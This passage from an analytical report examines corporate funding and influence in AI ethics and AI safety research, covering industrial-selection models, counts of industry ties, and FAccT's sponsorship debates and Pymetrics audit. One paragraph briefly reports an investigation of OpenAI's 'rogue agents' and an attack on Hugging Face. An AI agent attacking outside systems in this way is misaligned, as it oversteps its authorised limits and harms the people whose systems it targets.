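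Their model has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. In each round the company decides whether to fund each scientist, and it learns only about those it has funded. The company becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if that scientist's result suits it. It also makes half of its choices at random, so that it doesn't commit too early to scientists who only looked promising in the first few rounds.

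The company still disrupted the consensus, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods were more varied. With enough variety, it could even lead the community to the wrong answer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had not expected this. Philosophers of science usually recommend diversity as a protection against bias, but here it gave the company more scientists to choose from.

The two studies' results differ mainly on remedies, because they tested different ones. The 2023 study added a funder that picks scientists at random. Its money helped the community reach the right answer, and with this funder present, the company needed a greater variety of methods to mislead the field. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude that awarding some grants by lottery is worth exploring, and note that most such schemes first reject weak proposals. They did not test merit-based grants, so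 their study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that such grants can worsen the bias.

Their model also leaves out turnover. No scientist retires or trains a successor, and each keeps the same method. The company misleads the field only by influencing which evidence gets produced. Industrial selection can therefore work without newcomers copying productive researchers, but the study can't show whether the copying rule is realistic. Only funded scientists in the model produce results, which gives the company more power than it would have in a field where people can do research without a grant.

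The objection that started the 2023 study is weaker than it looks. A company cannot know a researcher's exact success rate, but it can read the researcher's papers. Drug companies could learn from published papers, without years of trial and error, that Morganroth measured heartbeats and Lown's group counted deaths.

### How well the model fits AI ethics

AI ethics has the variety of methods that industrial selection requires. One researcher might measure how often a hiring program misjudges applicants from different groups, another might interview rejected applicants, and another might ask whether employers should use such software at all. A company can lower error rates and advertise the improvement. It can fund the first researcher and sincerely admire the work without ever speaking to the other two.

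Companies also have the means to select researchers. Besides money, they can offer data and computing power, which raise a researcher's output much as extra trials do in the model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that industrial selection is already a risk in research on social media. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false posts. These studies direct attention to users' behaviour and away from the platforms' design. Researchers with industry ties often become editors and reviewers at leading journals, where they can favour the approaches they know without any misconduct. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examines how selectively companies invest in particular researchers. Such evidence is more relevant to the model than a count of funded AI researchers, which shows how much money is available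 but not whether companies choose people for their methods.

The copying rule is more doubtful. Many newcomers to AI ethics bring methods from law, philosophy or sociology, so they may be less likely to copy the field's most productive members. Companies also hire academics, and someone who leaves a university for a company laboratory will probably supervise fewer students. Either could weaken the effect, but testing this would require a study of who trained whom.

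The researchers in the model also trust each other's results completely. They never ask who paid for a study or why one laboratory keeps getting better results with the drug. People in AI ethics often ask about funding, and if they discount company-funded work, selection will influence them less, though they may also discount some sound research.

The hardest assumption to carry over to AI ethics is that there is a right answer. Patients either survived or they didn't, and a big enough trial could settle the matter. Some questions in AI ethics also have a right answer, such as whether a program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Others, such as whether the police should use facial recognition at all, depend partly on values, so no trial can settle them. Company money can still affect how much attention each question gets, but a critic who calls the result biased needs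 some view of how much attention each deserves. Holman quotes the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín's doubt that any research agenda is the "epistemically correct" one, but replies that some agendas are still plainly harmful, as the tobacco industry's was.

The model shows that money can bias a field without changing anyone's mind, but it does not rule out that money changes minds too. Testing this in AI ethics would require comparing what the same researchers wrote before and after a company funded them, and including people like Winkle whose funding stopped. If their views were already favourable and stayed the same, the company was selecting researchers who agreed with it. If their criticism softened after the money arrived, conflicts of interest would be the better explanation. The distinction matters for the remedy because disclosure rules are meant to expose authors whom money may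 have swayed, and every researcher in the model could truthfully say that it had not swayed them.

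## Measured industry ties in AI and technology research

Company money can bias a field only if it reaches the people who work in it, so researchers have started by counting how many of them have industry ties. They usually find that many do. These counts measure exposure, which may have no effect on what a person writes. For example, Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of Google, would have a tie under several of these researchers' definitions because she once worked there.

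### Faculty at four universities

For a much-cited count published in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and checked the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. They then widened their definition of industry ties to include anyone whose doctoral or postdoctoral work a company had funded or who had ever worked for one, even as an intern. Professors counted as AI ethics faculty if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages exclude people whose records were unknown.

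| Faculty | Had received company funding | Had any financial tie | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 118 of 267 |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 52 of 135 |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 16 of 49 |

AI ethics faculty were not much more likely than AI faculty in general to have received company money, so the figures don't support the idea that companies target ethicists in particular. Companies fund a lot of AI research, and many of the computer scientists who write about ethics also do that research, which Abdalla and Abdalla name as a possible confounder. The gap between 97% of ethics faculty and 88% of AI faculty amounts to three people, since 32 of the 33 ethics faculty had ties and 29 would have had them at the AI faculty's rate. The 88% may be slightly wrong, because the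 paper's figures for AI faculty at each university don't add up to its total of 75.

The unknown records matter more. The share of ethics faculty who had received company money would fall from 58% to 39% if none of the 16 with unknown funding had received any, and rise to 71% if all of them had. The definition of an industry tie is also very broad, so a professor who spent one summer at Microsoft twenty years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated, pleasant contact with companies makes the companies' view of ethics easier to adopt, though they do not claim that an old fellowship consciously biases anyone. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

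Later sources have overstated these figures. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that "84% of CS professors receive at least some industry funding". This is apparently the 84% in the table, which covers four elite universities and includes people whose only tie was having once worked for a company. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with an industry tie at some point. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe this as 59% of such papers in "top AI journals".

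### Recent ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues released in January 2026, counts only industry ties recent enough that a journal's rules require authors to disclose them. The limit is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. This excludes old internships, which are weak grounds for suspicion. The paper covers social media research rather than AI research, but nobody seems to have checked AI ethics papers as carefully.

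The researchers collected 295 papers from these journals and their sister titles. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their employees. They found a disclosable tie for 49% of the papers, give or take about six percentage points. Only 20% showed any tie in the text, including in the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

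The mix of funding, employment and collaboration was much the same whether or not the authors had disclosed anything, so the data do not suggest that authors declare funding more reliably than past collaborations, such as a paper written with someone at Meta.

Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, which the researchers measured in years of funding or collaboration with each company. The share of papers with ties is much higher because one author with a tie is enough to count a paper. People with ties also publish more in these journals, and almost everyone who wrote six or more of the papers had a tie.

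The study estimates that about 80% of the 295 papers had an industry tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer, which the researchers call "industrial saturation". In 194 of the papers, an author or editor had a known tie, which left 101. Because most reviewers are anonymous, the researchers used the 82 whose names were public, of whom 29.9% had a recent tie. If each of the 101 papers had two reviewers like these, the chance that at least one of the two had a tie would be 1 − 0.701², or 51%. That would add about 51 papers, for a total of 245 out of 295, or 83%. The published estimate is a little lower, at 79.9%, with a likely range of 74% to 85%.

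A figure like this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because a paper counts if even one person involved has a tie. If 30% of the people in a field have ties and are scattered at random, a paper with two authors, an editor and two reviewers has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of involving at least one of them, even though most people in the field are independent. A paper also counts if its only connection is a reviewer who received a Microsoft grant three years ago, even if that reviewer recommended rejecting it.

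The researchers found that 11% (only about six) of the papers that went to editors with industry ties were by the editor's own recent co-authors. Editors are supposed to leave such papers to someone else. The researchers found no such cases among editors without industry ties.

The study probably misses many ties. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public records they had used for authors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

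The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines. They were rarer in work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm that the platforms themselves cause. This pattern would fit a preference among companies for supporting research on their users' mistakes, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or chose scientists who already had these priorities.

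### Company funding, authors and models in AI research

Studies of AI research itself cover far more papers but use cruder measures. Gnewuch and Ruas counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. By that measure, about 10% of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 were industry-funded. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) studied language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, and looked instead for authors who worked for companies. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one company author, and in 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so nearly all of these papers were collaborations.

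Companies' share of AI papers is not rising everywhere. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with company authors at five AI conferences had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, papers with company authors have also documented the details needed to repeat an experiment better than purely academic papers have. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academic and company researchers write AI papers together much less often than they would if they chose co-authors at random. This offers little reassurance about corporate influence, because most people write with colleagues at their own institution, and a list of authors doesn't show who paid for the computers.

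Industry-funded papers are cited more often. Gnewuch and Ruas report a median of 86 citations for them, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Some of these citations acknowledge useful software that companies release, such as Meta's PyTorch, which thousands of researchers use. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

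Two of their headline findings are weaker than they sound. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, by the number of papers in the group. The threshold for "highly cited" therefore differed between groups. It was 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding.

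They also call industry-funded research increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded work about 2% more than average. By the same measure, papers with non-industry funding and papers with no funding each showed a stronger tendency to cite their own group.

Researchers can also depend on companies without taking their money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading language-processing conference. Of these, 44 had a company author and 87 used a pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large amount of data. Companies make nearly all such models. Of the 50 purely academic papers, 43 used a pre-trained model.

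Aitken and colleagues also report that these papers cited company work at more than three times the expected rate of 13.3%, an estimate of industry's share of the field's papers in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg, who covered a somewhat different set of papers and used their own rules to identify companies, put that share at 36%. Company work made up a majority of the most important 2022 citations in the sample. A bare majority would be about 3.8 times the first estimate but only 1.4 times the second, so the size of the excess depends heavily on which estimate is used. Aitken and colleagues say their work is "not proof of industry capture".

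### The risks that companies and universities study

Companies might produce a large share of a field's research without changing which questions researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research topics of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as "clinician" or "disinformation". They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

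In the study, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk areas. The table gives the number of papers on some of these topics, with their share of each group's total output in brackets.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
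| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Auditing and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI products in use. On these figures, universities neglect them nearly as much. The gap between them comes mostly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities often have medical schools, so their lead in medicine is not surprising. Companies gave about twice as much attention as universities to false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits the theory that commercial interests shape the companies' research, but the numbers are small.

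Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall than universities did (16% compared with 12%). Most of their work in this area was about training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias.

The keyword search would miss a paper that described a harm in other words. The comparison also groups researchers by employer rather than funding source, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university researcher. If company money shifts what professors study, the two groups will look more alike than they would without it.

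Academics have reasons to avoid research on real users regardless of who funds them, since running a benchmark is much easier than following a thousand chatbot users for a year. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in universities. The main practical obstacles to research with human participants were a lack of time, money and access to people. Technical researchers also tended to value such research less.

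### Dependence in AI safety research

No comparable count of recent ties seems to exist for AI safety research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the five companies produced 383 of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or about a third. The sample includes only eleven institutions, so this is not the companies' share of the whole field. But the figure shows that much of the research on whether these companies' models are safe comes from their own employees.

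Outside the companies, most of the known philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders from August 2026, estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025. That is more than 70% of the total for all funders listed. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expect to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from their main partner, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its share is "concentrated" and says other funders could correct its blind spots.

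Organizations with a direct stake in AI developers are also becoming funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026, according to the bulletin. That would be about a seventh of the expected total.

These figures are best guesses that include some double counting and leave out companies' own research and most government spending. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a collection of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, claims that government grants overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it records only about $335 million in grants of every kind since the start of 2024, less than the bulletin attributes to Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, so it must be missing a good deal of philanthropy. Nobody knows what share of AI safety research companies pay for.

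Holden Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that the seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, worth about $38 billion at the company's valuation that February. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, refuses money from AI companies, while Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, accepts it. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Transformer also has an interest here because, as it discloses, Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

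The prospect of this money does not stop everyone from criticising Anthropic. Eight months after that article, the Center for AI Safety organised the public statement against the company. Groups that considered signing or criticising the company but decided not to are harder to identify, because they would leave no record.

A research group that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access to their models. METR cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the leading developers. Access is harder to replace than a donor, because only a model's developer can let an outside group test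 it before release.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, so OpenAI did not control its budget, but OpenAI did choose whom to invite.

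The Next Web warns that funding for this kind of scrutiny could increasingly depend on AI companies' share prices, and could run out in a crash just when it is most needed. That risk to budgets is real, but it differs from the risk that investigators will soften their findings to please a company.

Access also comes with secrecy. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's confidentiality rules cover its relationships with AI developers, its funding, and information about unreleased models. These rules make it harder for outsiders to judge how much METR depends on any one company.

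### Talent, computing power and data

The innocent explanation for these ties is that companies have things researchers need. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, made this case in a comment on the Princeton CITP post, suggesting that companies have hired so many professors that academically minded people, rather than executives, may be setting the companies' research agenda. Company papers get many citations partly because the laboratories are large and employ outstanding researchers. On many technical questions, such as how to make models more reliable, universities, companies and governments want the same research.

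The need for computing power also explains much of academics' reliance on industry. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 11 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2023, cost well over $1.3 million. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, so academics who want to study such models have little choice but to use ones that companies built.

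The need for data is a less convincing explanation, at least for the pattern in social media research. Ties were least common in work on platform dynamics, where a company's internal data would be most useful. If researchers formed ties mainly to get data, ties should be most common there. Researchers may have relied on the data that Twitter used to give away, or companies may have been reluctant to help with studies that could embarrass them. In the second case, companies would have influenced the field through researchers' need for data.

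A tie to industry can do harm even when there is a good reason for it, because the researchers who most need a company's computers also have the most to lose by annoying it. Dietterich's argument is strongest for technical problems on which everybody agrees. He accepts that academic research has to act as a counterweight to industry on contested questions, such as who gains and loses power when companies deploy AI.

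### How to isolate influence

None of these studies tests whether papers with industry ties reach conclusions more favorable to the companies, which the reviews of drug trials did test. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same comparison could be made for researchers who receive company grants.

A study of whether company funding changes what researchers publish needs a comparison group, because a topic may go out of fashion regardless of funding. The best group would be applicants whom the company narrowly rejected. For example, the share of funded researchers' papers that discuss harm from the company's products might fall from 30% before the grants to 20% three years later. If the rejected applicants' share fell from 30% to 26% over the same period, the grants would explain about six of the ten percentage points. The people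 classifying the papers should not know who received the money.

This design could still miss some of the influence, because researchers who want a grant may drop topics awkward for the company before they apply, and the rejected applicants will have done so too. To detect this, the study would have to start several years before the company announced the grants and include similar researchers who never applied.

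Comparing individuals also cannot detect industrial selection. That would require comparing whole topics before and after a company starts or ends a funding programme, or before and after a sudden change in access to data. If studies of X declined after it began charging for data while studies of other platforms did not, that would be good evidence that access affects what people study.

Much of this requires only published papers and public announcements. The comparison with rejected applicants is the most informative, but only the company has a list of those applicants.

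## The FAccT conference as a case study

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a leading venue for research on harms from algorithms. It became a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, in 2018. Its ninth meeting received a record 985 full papers, up from 812 (FAccT, 2026). Technology companies sponsor FAccT and employ some of its organisers and authors, while many papers by other authors criticise those companies. Members have argued about this openly since 2021, and FAccT has published enough of its accounts and rules for outsiders to follow the argument.

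### The Pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., FAccT 2021) examined software from the hiring company Pymetrics. Job applicants perform tasks similar to IQ test questions, and a model scores how closely they resemble the employer's successful staff. Pymetrics says it checks each model against the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines before an employer uses it. The rule says each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, so if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should too. If a model fails, Pymetrics retrains it until it complies. The auditors mainly checked whether the company's code did this, and reported that the tool met the standard.

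*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses this audit as its main example of conflicted research. Pymetrics funded the audit, agreed its scope with the researchers and employed four of the audit paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. Christo Wilson, the Northeastern University professor who led the audit, sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

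The published paper disclosed the funding and the limits on the work, but Young and colleagues did not think this solved the problem. They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if Pymetrics had failed. If they are right, the published record of such audits will consist mostly of passes, even if each audit is honest. They also objected that the auditors had accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness. A tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still reject good candidates from every group for bad reasons.

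The auditors call their method a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a company's system with its consent. They say Pymetrics did not materially alter their methods or results. Wilson adds on the web page *Algorithm Audits* that the company did not know in advance which tests the team would run. Wilson also published the research contract, a lightly redacted audit report and an agreement not to work for Pymetrics' competitors, so critics can debate the actual terms.

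Without Pymetrics's cooperation, the team could not have read the code. Researchers who study hiring discrimination often send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. That method would not work well here, because the company's models score how people perform on tasks. Researchers would have had to recruit many real people from each group, and they would have learned about only one employer's model at a time. They still wouldn't have known whether the company tested its models as it claimed.

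The auditors needed privileged access to answer their question, but they did not need Pymetrics to pay them or co-write the paper. A foundation could have paid for the same work, and Pymetrics could have published its own response. Young and colleagues point out that the audit paper cites definitions under which an external auditor has neither a formal association with the company nor privileged access. This is a good reason not to call the audit external, but nobody who met those definitions could have read the source code.

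Reading the code also left open how the tool affected applicants in practice. According to Classet, a vendor of hiring software, a Stanford-led team analysed 4.1 million applications that Pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. In about one role in ten, the tool selected at least one group at a rate low enough to attract scrutiny under federal rules. Pymetrics's own audits had shown no bias because they averaged all the jobs together.

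For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for two jobs. Men pass at a rate of 60% for both, while women pass at 70% for the first and 40% for the second. On average 55% of women pass, which is 92% of the men's rate and looks fine. But for the second job their rate is only 67% of the men's.

The 2021 audit could still have been right, because a model can pass a test before an employer uses it and then treat groups unequally among real applicants. But a customer who heard that outsiders had audited the product might well have thought the question of bias was settled. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

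Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited", and Young and colleagues say it used the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing. But the company web page they cite is dated May 2020, and *Algorithm Audits* says the team did its work that summer. Unless Pymetrics later rewrote the page, the page is evidence that the company valued an outside audit, but not that it needed FAccT's approval.

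### The case against the conference

Young and colleagues blamed both FAccT and the authors. FAccT's reviewers do not see authors' names, so they had no author list showing that half of them worked for Pymetrics. In 2021, FAccT also did not require full funding disclosures during review. Anonymity protects little-known researchers from prejudice, but it also hides conflicts of interest. FAccT added more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, but in 2026 it still told authors to leave their names, affiliations and acknowledgements out of submissions.

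The broader complaint was that FAccT publishes sponsored and critical research side by side, which gives both the same authority. Critics who review or publish there therefore lend their reputations to work they might reject. Young and colleagues wanted a register of research funding across computing, explicit debates at the conference and many more activists among its participants, perhaps a majority.

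Young and colleagues went too far in saying that corporate capture had "foreclosed the possibility" of FAccT welcoming critical voices. FAccT published their paper, and it had already published the one Google told Timnit Gebru to retract. In 2025 it also held a session on corporate power in military AI spending. Young and colleagues cite scholars who argue that criticism from within a university helps to legitimise the university. But if publishing criticism and refusing to publish it are both signs of capture, nothing FAccT does could count against the charge.

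Corporate money at FAccT has also paid for events that its critics like. At the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, Facebook hosted a lavish reception, while Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a day of activist workshops. Young and colleagues call the workshops the most successful example of FAccT featuring activists, but add that they made Google look radical. Young and colleagues disclosed that one of them had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research and that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor socially.

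Other members shared some of these worries, but it is hard to say how many. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Industry influence was the second major theme in criticisms of FAccT as a venue, after the quality of peer review. One respondent said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research", while others hoped industry could find a way to contribute. The paper does not report how many respondents raised the subject. The response rate was also only 6.5%, so people with strong complaints may be overrepresented.

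### Where the money came from

After members sent a letter of concern, FAccT's Executive Committee commissioned a review of its sponsorship policy. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) covers only sponsorship of the conference itself, not company-funded research such as the Pymetrics audit. The review acknowledges that Barocas had a conflict of interest because he worked for Microsoft, a sponsor.

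In 2022 sponsors gave FAccT $365,000, enough to cover nearly half of its $786,500 in expenses. Companies provided 71% of this, including $75,000 each from DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon, and foundations provided the rest. FAccT depended less on companies than computing conferences usually do. Klaudia Jaźwińska's survey of 25 leading computer science conferences, published by Princeton CITP, found no non-profit among the ten organisations that sponsored the most conferences.

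Barocas and Hildebrandt list six risks, which they say apply to foundations as well as companies:

- Sponsors may influence which questions researchers ask.
- They may influence how researchers present their results.
- They may gain legitimacy from their association with the conference.
- People who object to a sponsor may stay away.
- Sponsors may gain an advantage in recruiting.
- A conference that depends on a sponsor may find its demands hard to refuse.

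FAccT has good rules against direct interference. Sponsors pay into a general fund and have no say over papers, speakers or prizes. But these rules can't stop a student from avoiding a topic that might annoy a future employer.

The main argument for sponsorship is that it helps more people afford to attend. In 2022 FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, more than the $187,000 it collected in registration fees. To replace the $260,000 it received from companies, it would have had to raise fees by about 140%, even if nobody stayed away because of the price.

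A more basic conference, with no catering or travel grants, would have been much easier to fund without company money. The review puts the cost of the essentials (the venue, streaming, an online platform, event management and ACM's fee) at $386,500, almost $200,000 more than the conference collected in fees. But those items add up to only $336,500 in the review's own table, so the gap was about $150,000. Foundations gave $105,000, and a 24% rise in fees would have covered the rest.

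Barocas and Hildebrandt also compare sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is poor because a company can refuse to pay and gets publicity if it pays. They argue more convincingly that many foundations depend on fortunes made in industry, and that a conference that relies on them competes for money with campaign groups that have fewer alternatives.

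FAccT's Steering Committee, a large advisory body, voted against taking money from Google and Meta for the 2022 conference but accepted money from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. It is hard to think of a principle that would exclude Google's money but allow DeepMind's. The review does not explain the votes, but it raises the concern that members may reject only companies that have recently been in the news. Gebru had served on FAccT's Executive Committee while working at Google, so Google's treatment of her may have mattered to many members.

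Barocas and Hildebrandt advised against detailed criteria for sponsors. They feared that criteria would lead to legalistic disputes, and that a company that met them could claim FAccT's approval. They preferred a statement that accepting money does not imply endorsement. Such a statement is less convincing when members have just voted to refuse two other companies, because a sponsor that gets through such a vote appears to have passed a test.

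Sponsorship is also a poor measure of a company's presence. Microsoft gave $5,000 in 2022, the smallest contribution, but it advertised 17 accepted papers, a keynote and nine Steering Committee members at that year's conference. The review found that 18 of the committee's 72 members had ties to frequent sponsors.

### What FAccT changed

The Steering Committee voted on new rules in October 2023. The table compares some of the review's recommendations with the by-laws that FAccT (2023) adopted.

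| Recommendation | In the by-laws? |
|---|---|
| Steering Committee members disclose their employers and funding | Yes, covering at least five years |
| No more than one Executive Committee member from any organisation, and one from industry | Yes, for new appointments |
| No sponsor provides more than 20% of sponsorship | As an aim |
| FAccT publishes what each sponsor gave | Yes |
| No more than two Steering Committee members from any organisation | No |
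| Members do not vote on sponsors that employ or fund them, or on those sponsors' competitors | No |
| FAccT sets a quota for industry's share of sponsorship | No |

The missing rules would probably have reduced companies' influence the most. The 20% limit makes FAccT less dependent on any one company, but five companies giving 20% each could still provide all of its funding.

FAccT has put some of the reforms into practice. It publishes detailed disclosures for its Executive Committee, one of which mentions a member's 2020 internship at Microsoft Research. The limit on industry members applies only to that committee, and the area chairs listed for 2026 include staff from Microsoft and Google.

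FAccT's by-laws require it to post each sponsor's contribution online, but its *Sponsorship Policy* commits it only to presenting a projected budget at the conference and sharing the final one with members on Slack. No public breakdown by sponsor seems to exist for any year after 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies still provide most of the sponsorship. FAccT still offers sponsorship packages for $10,000 to $75,000. The most expensive includes a logo at the venue, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

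### What members want

At FAccT's 2025 town hall meeting, a member who raised concerns about corporate funding received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, found that opinion was more divided than the ovation suggested. They asked people at a conference session to write statements about FAccT, then invited the wider community to vote on them online and add their own. The 128 participants cast 4,531 votes.

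Only 34% agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, while 43% disagreed and the rest passed. More agreed (38%) than disagreed (28%) that it should take only as much industry money as it needs to operate. But 72% opposed reducing the conference's reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and only 3% were in favour. Many members may dislike company money but prefer it to a conference that poorer colleagues can't attend.

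Another statement said that FAccT should scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers and include more people and topics from outside the United States and Europe. No more than 50 people voted on it, and 72% agreed, but some may have been supporting only the second proposal.

The participants chose to take part and made up only about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main Slack channel. Someone with several devices could have voted more than once. These are serious limits, but a standing ovation is even weaker evidence of what most members think, because people who disagree may not want to stay seated in front of their colleagues. Dudy and colleagues themselves used computing power that Google provided.

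### How far the case applies elsewhere

FAccT is probably better placed than most conferences to refuse corporate sponsorship, because its members study accountability professionally and are unusually likely to demand it from their own conference. By contrast, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, lists Meta, Apple and Alibaba Cloud among its 2026 sponsors. FAccT has attracted a record number of papers since it refused two of the world's richest companies, so a conference can evidently survive such a decision, though it may be harder for one that cannot get funding from foundations.

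The votes and accounts can't show whether company money changed what researchers wrote. Comparing papers from before and after FAccT refused Google and Meta as sponsors would not settle this either, because sponsors never selected the papers and many authors kept their other ties to the two companies. A commenter on Jaźwińska's article argued that companies spend a negligible amount on conferences compared with hiring researchers. If FAccT refused every corporate sponsor, it would still receive papers from researchers those companies employ and from professors whose grants they fund.

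## Whether voluntary ethics weakens regulation and public pressure

Many critics of corporate ethics care less about any one advisory board or conference than about the laws that voluntary efforts might prevent. They argue that regulatory pre-emption begins when a company voluntarily does something, such as testing its hiring software for bias, and people hear about it. Voters or officials conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem and want a binding rule less, so legislators drop, weaken or delay the bill. Obradovich and colleagues thought it natural to conclude, with the most powerful companies working on the problems, that "surely these problems will soon be solved".

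*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) models the fall in support as a result of how much people think companies already do. When people believe companies are doing more, they expect further regulation to do less good, because there is less left to fix. They also expect further improvement to cost more, because companies have presumably made the cheap improvements first. Both changes reduce public demand for a little more regulation. A company can strengthen the belief that it is doing more by advertising what it already does, as well as by actually doing more.

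Pre-emption can benefit the public if a company does everything a law would have required, because the state saves the cost of enforcing one. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a mathematical model to show that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A country may therefore pass a law several years later than it otherwise would have.

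### Ethics as a substitute for law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new name for industry self-regulation. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing at a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. A DeepMind project had used the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government. Talking about ethics let the speaker praise the company even though its use of the data raised an awkward legal question.

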